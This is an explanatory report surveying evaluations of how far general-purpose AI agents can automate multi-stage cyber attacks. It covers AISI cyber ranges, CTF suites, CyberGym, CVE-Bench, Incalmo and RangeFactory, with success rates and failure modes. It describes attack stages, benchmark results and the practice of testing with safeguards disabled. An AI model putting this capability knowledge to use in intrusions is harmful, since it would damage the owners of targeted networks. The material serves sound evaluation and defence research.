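# Can general-purpose AI automate complex cyber operations end to end? The evidence

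## What does it mean to automate a cyber operation end to end?

A cyber operation is a series of actions taken through computer networks to achieve one goal, such as stealing a company's designs or removing an intruder who is after them. Software has long done much of the labour in these operations, like scanning machines and sorting logs, while people did the planning. General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, can do many kinds of task and were not built only for hacking. They might take over the planning as well. Automating an operation end to end means that a person states the goal and the AI carries out every stage, with nobody directing the steps in between.

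A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a network, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again.

Full automation matters because skilled attackers are few and each can handle only so many targets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, removing the need for human involvement could let attackers work at much greater scale, though as of February 2026 nobody had reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack in the real world.

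### The stages, by purpose

The usual vocabulary for cyber operations comes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It groups techniques under "tactics", and a tactic is the attacker's reason for an action. The list for company networks has 15 tactics, but six are enough to follow an invented case. Calder makes industrial sensors and has 300 employees, and an attacker wants the design files for its next product.

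The first stage is reconnaissance, in which the attacker tries to find out which of Calder's systems can be reached from the internet, which suppliers it uses and who works there. Most of what turns up is useless, so much of the skill is deciding what to follow up. Initial access is the first foothold inside the network. In this story it is the laptop of a sales assistant, who has no permission to open design files.

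Privilege escalation means gaining more rights than the sales assistant has. Lateral movement means going from that laptop to other machines and accounts until one of them can reach the design server. In practice, the attacker alternates between the two and has to remember which account opens which machine, while many of the openings don't help reach the server. The final step is the objective, which here is finding the right files and copying them out. A saboteur would follow much the same path but destroy data at the end.

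Staying undetected is only loosely a stage, because it matters throughout the operation and a clumsy action at any point can undo everything before it. In April 2026, MITRE split its old category for it in two: stealth, which means looking like normal activity, and defence impairment, which means breaking the tools defenders use to detect attacks (*Updates*, 2026).

Calder's defenders also run an operation, which has four stages. First they detect something odd, here a sales account connecting to a server it has never used. Then they investigate whether the assistant is just helping a colleague and, if not, how the intruder got in and what else the intruder touched. They contain the intrusion by cutting off the affected machines and accounts, preferably without stopping the factory. Finally, they repair the damage by closing the way in, restoring systems and checking that nothing of the intrusion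 remains. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives organisations similar advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists rapid detection and response, being able to isolate and recover systems while critical services keep running, and dealing with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days".

The defensive chain looks shorter, but an attacker needs only one route that works, while a defender who finds four of five compromised accounts still has to find the fifth. Containment also does damage when the alarm is false, so letting an agent disconnect a production line is much riskier than letting it detect intrusions.

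### What researchers put in front of an agent

Most evidence about these abilities comes from tests, and the oldest common format is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF. Ghanem (2025), writing from inside the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, described the set-up in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. The player connects to a vulnerable server, looks for a hidden string and scores by returning it. Graders only have to compare the answer with the correct string, so it is easy to run hundreds of CTFs. But CTFs lack realism, because their networks are usually flat (every machine can see every other), with few false trails and hardly any defensive monitoring.

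A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which someone can try a whole attack or defence. Ghanem argued that ranges resemble the systems people worry about, that they can measure effects other than finding a string, such as whether data left the network, and that their layout forces an agent to backtrack and to apply what it learns in one part of the network to another. Ranges also leave things out. At the time of Ghanem's talk, AISI's ranges assumed that the attacker already had initial access.

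Some tests involve a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* explains that a tester can imitate one by giving the agent only the vulnerable code. An easier version adds a description of the flaw or the patch that fixes it. Two scores for "exploiting vulnerabilities" can therefore measure different things, depending on what the agent was given.

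Results also depend heavily on the token budget and on safeguards. The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, and it serves as a measure of computing effort. AISI has published some CTF results with budgets of up to 2.5 million tokens and others with up to 50 million, and a model that fails with the smaller budget might succeed with the larger one. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a deployed model from helping with attacks. AISI runs its cyber tests with the model providers' filters switched off because it wants to know the most a model can do, which differs from what an ordinary customer could get out of the public product.

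### Four scales in one phrase

"End to end" sounds like a yes-or-no property. In use it runs together at least four things that vary separately.

One is the range of stages covered. *CyScenarioBench*, a test suite from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, distinguishes a single task, a path (several dependent steps along one branch of an attack) and a campaign (a full attack with several possible routes and plenty of uncertainty). Only the campaign corresponds to the Calder story, and even a campaign may skip the early stages. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error in Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, placed the models further inside than the researchers intended, in what AISI called a position of "assumed compromise". Success from that position leaves initial access largely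 untested.

Whether an operation is automated end to end also depends on whether it would have stalled without a person's help. Choosing the goal and building the scaffold beforehand are compatible with "end to end", but rescuing a stuck agent is not. The share of the work that the machine did can be a badly misleading measure. Ghanem described sessions in which a person sits in the agent's loop and offers hints between actions. One such hint among a thousand machine actions is a tenth of a percent of the labour, but it may be the reason the attempt succeeded. Someone who only restarts failed runs is a borderline case, so it is fair to report the restarts.

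Another factor is the strength of the target's defences, which has two parts that people often confuse. A hardened target has up-to-date patches, secure settings and several overlapping controls. Active defenders are people or automated systems that watch a network and respond during an intrusion. Zero Energy had a good deal of hardening, including signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. But it had no security team or incident response, human or AI, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The NCSC's Peter Haigh therefore warned, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, that results on the range are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

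The last scale is reliability, meaning how often an attempt succeeds under the same conditions. AISI reports how many out of ten attempts complete its ranges. A single success shows that an operation is possible, but does not show whether an attacker could rely on it.

Two invented cases show how an operation can score high on some scales and low on others. In the first, someone tells an agent to steal the customer database of a small online shop. The shop's software is years out of date and nobody monitors its network. The agent carries out the whole operation, from reconnaissance to theft, with no further input, and succeeds in nine attempts out of ten. In the second, a criminal group uses an agent to attack a bank with modern controls and a security team on shift around the clock. The agent types nearly every command, but a person supplies a stolen login, reviews each move to a new system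 and twice redirects the agent when it gets stuck. Attacks like this succeed at one bank in thirty.

The shop attack gets the highest rating for stages, autonomy and reliability, but its target had almost no defences. The bank attack rates well on defences but poorly on the other three criteria. A newspaper could call either one "an attack run by AI", and a reader of both stories might conclude that AI can rob banks autonomously and reliably, which neither case supports.

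It isn't clear which case is more worrying. There are many neglected networks, and the shop agent can attack any of them without a skilled operator. The bank group's success rate is low, but that protects banks less than it seems to if the group can make many attempts. At one success in thirty, a group that tried a hundred similar banks would have about a 97% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. The main limit on the bank group is that a person has to review every move.

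### Why long chains are hard

Suppose an operation has 32 steps, as AISI's simulated corporate attack The Last Ones does, and every step must succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the operation succeeds with probability *p*³². If the agent gets one fresh retry at each step, a step fails only if both tries fail, so its probability of success rises to 1 − (1 − *p*)².

| Success per try | Whole chain, no retries | Whole chain, one retry per step |
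|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | over 99% |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't retry completes all 32 steps only 19% of the time. Making it perfect at one step raises that to just 20%. Halving its failure rate at every step, which would take a large gain in skill, raises it to 44%. Allowing one retry per step raises it to 92% without any gain in skill. For an agent that succeeds on 90% of tries, one retry per step has the same effect as raising that rate to 99%.

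A contest from April 2025 roughly fits this pattern. AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy, one-step challenges, on par with 403 human teams, but the humans did far better on the final multi-step challenges, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). This is little more than an illustration, because the models are long out of date and the figures come from the contest's organiser, which was launching a test range for AI agents.

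The steps of a real operation are not independent, which can make end-to-end success more or less likely than independence would predict. Some failures share a cause, such as the agent not understanding a particular network, so they tend to cluster in the same runs. If all the failures fell in the same 5% of runs, each step would still succeed 95% of the time, and so would the whole chain. If the failures were spread so that each run contained at least one, no run would finish. A 95% average success rate per step is therefore compatible with an end-to-end rate anywhere from 0% to 95%. Real networks also tend to offer more than one route, so a failed step doesn't necessarily end the operation.

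However, an early error can undermine later steps. An agent that wrongly concludes at step 5 that it controls an account may spend the next ten steps on a plan that cannot work. Irregular records similar failures, such as drifting context, dead-end plans and actions that no longer match the real state of the system. It also finds that models commonly do well on individual tasks but then fail to resolve errors they caused themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar problems in the systems it reviewed, including issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of the operation's state and failing to recover from simple errors without human help.

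A retry helps only if the agent notices the failure, still knows what state the operation is in and tries something different. The table's retry figures assume it always does. If it catches only half of its failures, the 92% chance of success falls to 43%. Retries are also riskier on a monitored network, because defenders may notice each failed attempt. At a 95% success rate per step, a full run of 32 steps contains 1.6 first-try failures on average.

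This is why recovering from errors generally matters more than skill at any one step. The exception is a step the agent cannot do at all. If no route avoids that step, the agent cannot complete the operation, even with unlimited retries and perfect performance on the other thirty-one steps.

Irregular's comparisons of particular models fit the argument. On bounded tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose published parameters anyone can run), showed technical depth comparable to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges, on which those three did better. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that the main gap is in sustained execution over long chains of dependent steps, not in the sophistication of the techniques. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, kept track of the attack's state and recovered from failed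 approaches more consistently, and *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* rates it substantially more reliable over long sessions. The scenarios are private, so outsiders can't check them, and the models differ in many ways besides their ability to recover. Still, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, when models were already doing well on many single tasks.

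## How well does AI perform on single cyber tasks?

The best general-purpose models now succeed at most bounded cyber tasks, including many that normally require a specialist with ten years' experience. In late 2023, they rarely succeeded at tasks above beginner level. AISI has tested models on such tasks throughout this period, so its results are useful for tracking the change.

### AISI's task suite

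The designer of a CTF task picks a skill and sets up a small system in which using that skill correctly leads to the hidden string. One task might require reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Another might require breaking a badly made encryption scheme. AISI's suite had 95 of these tasks in spring 2026 and 96 by the summer. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI built the advanced tasks with the security firms Irregular and Crystal Peak Security.

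AISI grades tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the breakdown for 70 of the tasks, a subset that allows comparison with older models:

| Level | Typical human solver | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
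| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Over 10 years | 8 |

AISI usually makes five or ten attempts per task, and a model's score at each level is its average success rate. This is stricter than counting the tasks a model solves at least once. A model with a 60% chance of solving each task would average 60%, but in five attempts it would solve about 99% of the tasks at least once. A model that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never the others would score 60% on both measures.

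The scaffold also affects the score. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that two weeks of improvements to the scaffold around one model raised its success rate on a set of development tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

In late 2023, models succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks. Two years later, the best models averaged 50%. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

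OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview soon afterwards. It scored 71.4% on the expert tasks, while in the same comparison Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The Decoder notes that the gap between the top two is within the margin of error. On the practitioner tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 99%.

It is unclear why Mythos Preview scored 73% in one comparison and 68.6% in the other. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, but that version was stronger on cyber tests, so it is unlikely to explain the lower score. A change in the set of tasks or a new round of attempts seems more plausible. The four percentages in the GPT-5.5 comparison all fit a test of 21 tasks with five attempts each (75, 72, 55 and 51 successes out of 105), though this is only an inference. On a test of that size, 73% would be 77 successes, five more than Mythos Preview's 72,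 and chance alone could easily produce that difference. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview would be three successes.

AISI's later results on the suite are for open-weight models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On the tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on average and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

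As of 25 November 2026, AISI's blog had no score for GPT-6 Astra on this suite. OpenAI's own figures suggest another large gain on at least some single tasks. On SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI obtained its highest cyber scores without the safeguards that ordinary users face.

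### How long a task can a model complete?

Once models solve nearly every task at a difficulty level, the success rate at that level stops showing progress. AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate. The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do without help.

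AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of each task in its suite by the time an expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 80%.

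The curve is logistic, an S-shape that falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones. One way to write it is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The success rate is 80% when (*t*/*h*)ᵏ equals 1/4.

AISI's own example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. This means that it should succeed four times in five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the suite. It does not mean that the model works for 16 minutes and stops. Nor does it reveal much about longer tasks, because that depends on the slope. If *k* were 1, Sonnet 4.5 would succeed half the time on 64-minute tasks and 12% of the time on eight-hour tasks. If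 *k* were 2, it would succeed half the time on 32-minute tasks and almost never on eight-hour ones. (Both slopes are invented for illustration.)

AISI measures the pace of progress by fitting an exponential to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length before answering appeared. Over a year, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI said in May 2026 that it couldn't tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

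These fits are open to doubt because they rest on few models. AISI checked them by leaving out one model at a time, and the pre-Mythos doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Work outside AISI gives similar rates. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) found a doubling time of roughly 5 months across five cyber benchmarks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, put it at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering from METR's data, excluding Mythos Preview.

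The estimates agree much less on the horizons themselves than on their growth rates, so the growth rates seem more reliable. For the best models in mid-2025, Peters estimated a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, while AISI estimated over an hour at the same success rate. Some gap is unsurprising because Peters used different tasks and gave models only one attempt at each, but a tenfold gap means that a horizon is hard to interpret without knowing the test that produced it.

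AISI deliberately lowers scores by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without a limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon, and a fixed limit also makes old and new models comparable. However, the published horizons understate what the models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon for the leading models rises from about 2 hours to about 14.

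Even with the limit, the suite has few tasks left that are hard for these models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and as of May 2026 the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within the limit, and the sixth every time without it. To find the point where success drops below 80%, AISI needs long tasks on which the model sometimes fails, and for these models it has almost none. A steep curve that crosses 80% at 20 hours would fit perfect results on those six tasks about as well as a gentle one that crosses at 200 hours. The upper end of the estimate is therefore nearly unconstrained, and the 14-hour figure is already longer than the suite's longest task in May. AISI also has only a few human timings for these six tasks, so their lengths are uncertain too.

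GPT-5.5 failed nearly three in ten attempts at expert-level tasks but could solve all six of the longest tasks, so most of its failures must be on tasks that take people less than eight hours. The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model. AISI says more generally that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

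### Known flaws in real software

CTF designers build puzzles to have a solution, while other benchmarks use flaws that programmers made by accident, often in code far larger than anything in a CTF. The biggest of these benchmarks, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random inputs until something breaks. They are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not touch.

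In the main CyberGym task, an agent receives a program's code from before a flaw was fixed and a description of the flaw, including its approximate location and cause. The agent must write a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. A grader runs this input on the program before and after the fix. The input must crash only the unfixed version, because one that crashes both has probably hit some other bug. Variants of the task range from the hardest, where the agent receives only the code, to the easiest, where it also receives the description, the record of a crash and the fix.

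Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that security experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. In their first tests, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of the flaws. GPT-5 reproduced 7.7%, or 22.0% when it could reason before acting. Most of the successes were on simpler tasks that needed few steps and short inputs.

By April 2026, Anthropic had reported a score of 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) warns against comparing this directly with GPT-5's 22.0%, because Anthropic ran all 1,507 tasks itself, while GPT-5's score came from a subset of 300. But sampling error on 300 tasks is only a few percentage points. Differences in scaffolds or token budgets may explain part of the gap, though probably not most of it.

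Agents can also find flaws that nobody has described. They sometimes triggered a different bug from the one they were targeting, and some of these bugs were still in the latest version of the software. Wang and colleagues found 34 zero-days through these accidents and a deliberate search of 431 projects. Turning a crash into a working attack takes further work, though, since an attacker usually wants to control the program, not just stop it.

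*CVE-Bench* (2025) comes closer to that, because the agent has to exploit a running web application. It uses 40 flaws from the US government's vulnerability database, all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. Each application runs in isolated containers, and each task has a reference exploit, which shows that it can be solved. The agent gets a description of the flaw in the "one-day" version but not in the "zero-day" one.

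The first agents, in March 2025, scored between 7% and 12.5%, depending on the version and the scoring. In February 2026, OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex, using 34 of the 40 tasks. Both sets of scores came from version 1.0 of the benchmark, and *CyberEvolver* (2026) notes that later auditing found validity problems in its scoring. Version 2.0 fixed several of them. Version 2.1 also stopped counting uploading an arbitrary file as a success and required the agent to run its own code on the target. The scoring problems probably can't explain the whole rise, because they affected the 2025 scores too, but the 90% may still overstate how often the model could take over such an application.

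Newer benchmarks cover repairs as well as attacks. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find each of 920 real flaws, write an input that triggers it and produce a patch. "E2E" stands for end to end, which here means taking a single flaw from discovery to patch, so an agent could score 100% without ever moving from one machine to another.

The leading models score close together on another test of finding and patching bugs, Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026). On 5 November 2026, Wonder was first with 80.36%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 77.98% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.86%. The open-weight Kimi K3 was eighth, about five points behind Wonder. MiMo V2.6 Flash, in seventh, cost 5 cents per test, against $3.66 for Wonder. Either the remaining tasks are unusually hard for every model, or good performance on this kind of work has become cheap and widespread,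 or both.

### What a single-task score leaves out

In all of these tests, somebody has already chosen the target. Even in the hardest version of CyberGym, the agent receives one program that is known to contain a flaw. An agent looking for a way into Calder, the invented sensor company, would not know whether any system it could reach had a flaw. A 90% success rate against vulnerable applications doesn't measure how well an agent would find which applications are vulnerable.

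Errors also do less damage within a single task. A CyberGym agent can submit an input, read the program's response and try again, and nothing it breaks affects the next task. In a company's network, a bad guess might lock the account that the agent needs later. Single-task tests do measure some ability to recover, particularly when the task would take a person a full working day. AISI found that poor recovery was one reason many earlier models gained little from larger token budgets. Mythos Preview's perfect record on the six longest tasks suggests that it has largely overcome this weakness within a single problem.

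A CTF task also ends before the agent has to use what it has learned, such as a password, on another machine. Irregular's comparison of open-weight models suggested that long chains of steps require more than skill at single tasks, and AISI's results suggest the same. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's single tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 in The Last Ones, a simulated network. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on single tasks but fell behind the weaker Sonnet 4.5 in the simulation. AISI considers the simulation results weaker evidence than its single-task results because it has only a few simulated networks. It also cautions that when a model stalls partway through, its recorded progress doesn't show whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

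## Can AI agents complete a multi-step attack on a weakly defended network?

Yes, AI agents have been able to do this since April 2026, provided that the network is small and undefended and they start with a foothold inside it. That month, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish in three of ten attempts. No model had done so before. In 2025, the best general-purpose models rarely got anything of value out of a simulated network unless researchers wrote much of the attack software for them.

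### What models could do in 2025

Early experiments mostly copied the "assumed breach" exercise, in which a security team starts inside the network and sees how far it can get. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2026) investigated whether language models could run these exercises, partly because small firms and charities often can't afford human testers. The survey *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) describes a prototype that used two OpenAI models in a simulation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and permissions. The models found access points and moved laterally, which shows that they could perform some stages of an attack but not how often they would reach a goal.

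Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Incalmo*. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each. The goal was to copy out important files in ten of them and to gain full control of key machines in the other thirty. They modelled one network on the 2017 breach of Equifax, the credit-reporting company, in which attackers went through two web servers to reach 48 databases. All the flaws were publicly known, and none of the networks had defenders.

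At first, the models issued their own commands. The best performer was Claude Sonnet 4, working from instructions that the researchers had written with a security expert. It had five attempts of up to 75 minutes at each network, but it reached at least one valuable target in only 3 of the 40 networks. It captured at most 24% of the targets in any network.

The researchers then gave the same model, Sonnet 4, a helper layer called Incalmo. The model only has to choose among five broad tasks: scanning, moving to another machine, gaining more rights, searching for information and copying data out. Non-AI programs carry out each task using standard security tools. Other programs record the machines and footholds found so far and suggest possible routes. With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 reached at least one target in 37 of the 40 networks, and in 28 of them it did so on all five attempts. Successful attacks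 took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

Capturing one target in one attempt is a low bar for success. Even over five attempts, Sonnet 4 with Incalmo captured every target in only 9 networks. It sometimes fell short because it stopped after capturing one.

The results also depended more on the helper layer than on the model. When Singer and colleagues replaced the five broad tasks with 19 narrower actions, such as reading a file, none of ten models succeeded in any of ten networks. With the full layer, each model succeeded in at least six. In a further trial on three networks, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed in all of them when it had to do the work of every helper program itself, but succeeded in all of them when it replaced only the program for lateral movement.

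So models in 2025 could plan an attack reasonably well but could not execute it. Incalmo supplied much of the attacker's skill and relied on a library of ready-made exploits for known flaws. Lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but succeeded only 20–40% of the time in multi-step contests where they had to attack and defend at once.

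### The first complete attacks

In AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, an agent starts inside a simulated corporate network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would normally set off alerts. It can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit AISI uses when estimating time horizons.

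Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. AISI found that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, including its three complete attacks. GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few attempts. AISI also tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard and the agent couldn't retry, going from 3 to 6 in 10 would require the failure rate per step to fall from 3.7% to 1.6%.

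The average of 22 steps hints at where the first version of Mythos Preview failed. Its three complete attacks account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. If all the steps were equally hard, the unfinished attempts would have averaged about 12. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. One explanation is that the first half of the attack had become fairly routine for these models and a few hard steps follow, but seven attempts are too few to be confident.

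Some failures may be due only to the token limit. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would get further with more tokens.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems, the equipment that runs physical processes. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in May 2026.

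AISI concluded from the first results that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The attacks covered every stage after initial access and nobody directed the steps, but the targets had no defenders and the best success rate was 60%. AISI has since turned to hardened ranges such as Zero Energy.

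### Breaking in with less information

Researchers outside AISI have tested agents on a wider variety of networks, where the agent has to break into the first machine itself. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026), a Fudan University study published in June, used two kinds of task. In the web tasks, the agent receives the address of a real web application and looks for flaws to exploit. The 15 applications contain 110 flaws, including 18 zero-days and 36 that the researchers planted. In the network tasks, the agent receives the address of an entry point, breaks in and tries to take over as many machines as it can. The eight networks contain 156 internal machines, 113 of them decoys that lie on no attack route.

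GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, did best of six systems. Over three attempts, it averaged 16.1% on the web tasks and 31.7% on the network tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 14.5% on the web tasks and 15.0% on the network tasks. These Claude averages exclude 12 attempts in which it refused on safety grounds.

The 31.7% measures how far GPT-5.5 spread through the networks, based on the machines where it could prove that it had gained control, not the share of attacks it completed. The top agents took over nearly all of some networks but never got past the entry point in others. The figure also can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones. Liu and colleagues allowed at most 500 steps and two hours per network, so a lower score could reflect harder networks, tighter limits or both.

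On the web tasks, agents struggled mainly to find the flaws. They tended to stay on the obvious pages and miss those that appear only after several actions, such as logging in and placing an order. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Telling agents which pages contained flaws raised their success rates by up to 22 percentage points. With the fullest hints, GPT-5.5 reached success rates of 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the network tasks.

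A much larger study from August 2026 also varied how much the agent knew. Building a range by hand takes a lot of expert time, so Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, automated the work in three stages:

1. An AI agent attacks each of 257 packaged vulnerable systems separately. For the 239 that it can attack reliably, it records what access the attack requires and what access it provides.
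2. A second agent links three of these systems in a row inside a company-like network. Each one has to provide the access that the next attack needs. If the first attack only lets the intruder read files, for example, it can't lead to one that requires running commands. These checks cut 23,789 proposed combinations to 1,840.
3. A third agent, which has instructions for each individual attack, tries the whole chain. The researchers keep a network only if this agent reaches all three hidden objectives in order.

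This left 1,148 networks. They contain 287 different attack chains, each set in four networks with between about 7 and about 50 visible machines. In matched samples, 60% of the combinations that passed the second-stage checks worked from start to finish, compared with 4% of random combinations. The method discards any chain the third agent can't complete, which probably makes the remaining set somewhat easier. When Kimi K3 retried 150 rejected networks, it completed 12.

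Jiang and colleagues then tested four models without the attack instructions. Each model had one attempt per network at each level of information, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. At the lowest level, the model received only the entry address and the goal. At the highest, it also received the network's layout, the flaw in each target and any login details it would need.

| Model | Whole chain, least information | Whole chain, most information | First machine, most information | Share of those that then finished |
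|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 55.7% | 73.8% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 41.2% | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.1% | 36.2% | 57.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% | 23.5% | 44.3% | 53.0% |

Giving the model only the layout raised Kimi K3 slightly, from 15.4% to 20.1%. Most of the gain came from identifying the flaws and supplying the login details. But the flaws are all public, so naming one may also help a model reproduce an exploit from its training data, which means the gain doesn't purely measure how hard it is to find a way in.

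Jiang and colleagues give a conservative margin of error of 8 percentage points for each score with full information, so the gap between any model and the next one down could be due to chance.

### What happens after the first machine

Agents succeed less often with each additional machine in the chain. With full information, Kimi K3 captured the first machine in 73.8% of attempts, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. Across the four models, 24.5% to 47.0% of the attempts that captured the first machine failed to capture all three.

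The decline is mostly due to the chances of success at each machine multiplying, as they do in a 32-step chain, and doesn't show that each machine was harder to take than the one before. Kimi K3 took the first machine in 74% of attempts, the second in 87% of the attempts that had taken the first, and the third in 87% of those that had taken the second. The other three models also did better, on average, at each later machine than at the first. The higher rates at later machines are probably partly due to selection, since attempts in which the model refused or quickly gave up never reach the second machine. Jiang and colleagues note that they can't separate the difficulty of the later attacks from the difficulty of keeping track of a long operation, because that would require starting every model from the same foothold.

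Far fewer attacks continue past the first machine when the agent has to find the later flaws itself. In a separate set of Kimi K3 attempts with the least information, 46% captured at least one machine but only 15% captured all three. About a third of the attempts that captured one machine therefore went on to capture all three, compared with three-quarters when the model had full information. Many of the stalled attacks may have stopped because the model didn't find the next flaw, rather than because it couldn't sustain an attack.

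In one network from Liu and colleagues' study, agents had to take over an internal wiki, recover login details through it, use them to enter the company's code repository, and then find a new flaw by reading another application's code. Agents captured the wiki but didn't search it systematically, so they never discovered the rest of the route. No system in the study completed this chain, including PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed specifically for security testing.

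The problem is inconsistency, since GPT-5.5 did use what it found when attacking a different network. It took over an entry server, recovered an administrator's login there, used that login in the second part of the network and then compromised a machine in the third. It stopped just short of the end because it failed to obtain the login for the last service.

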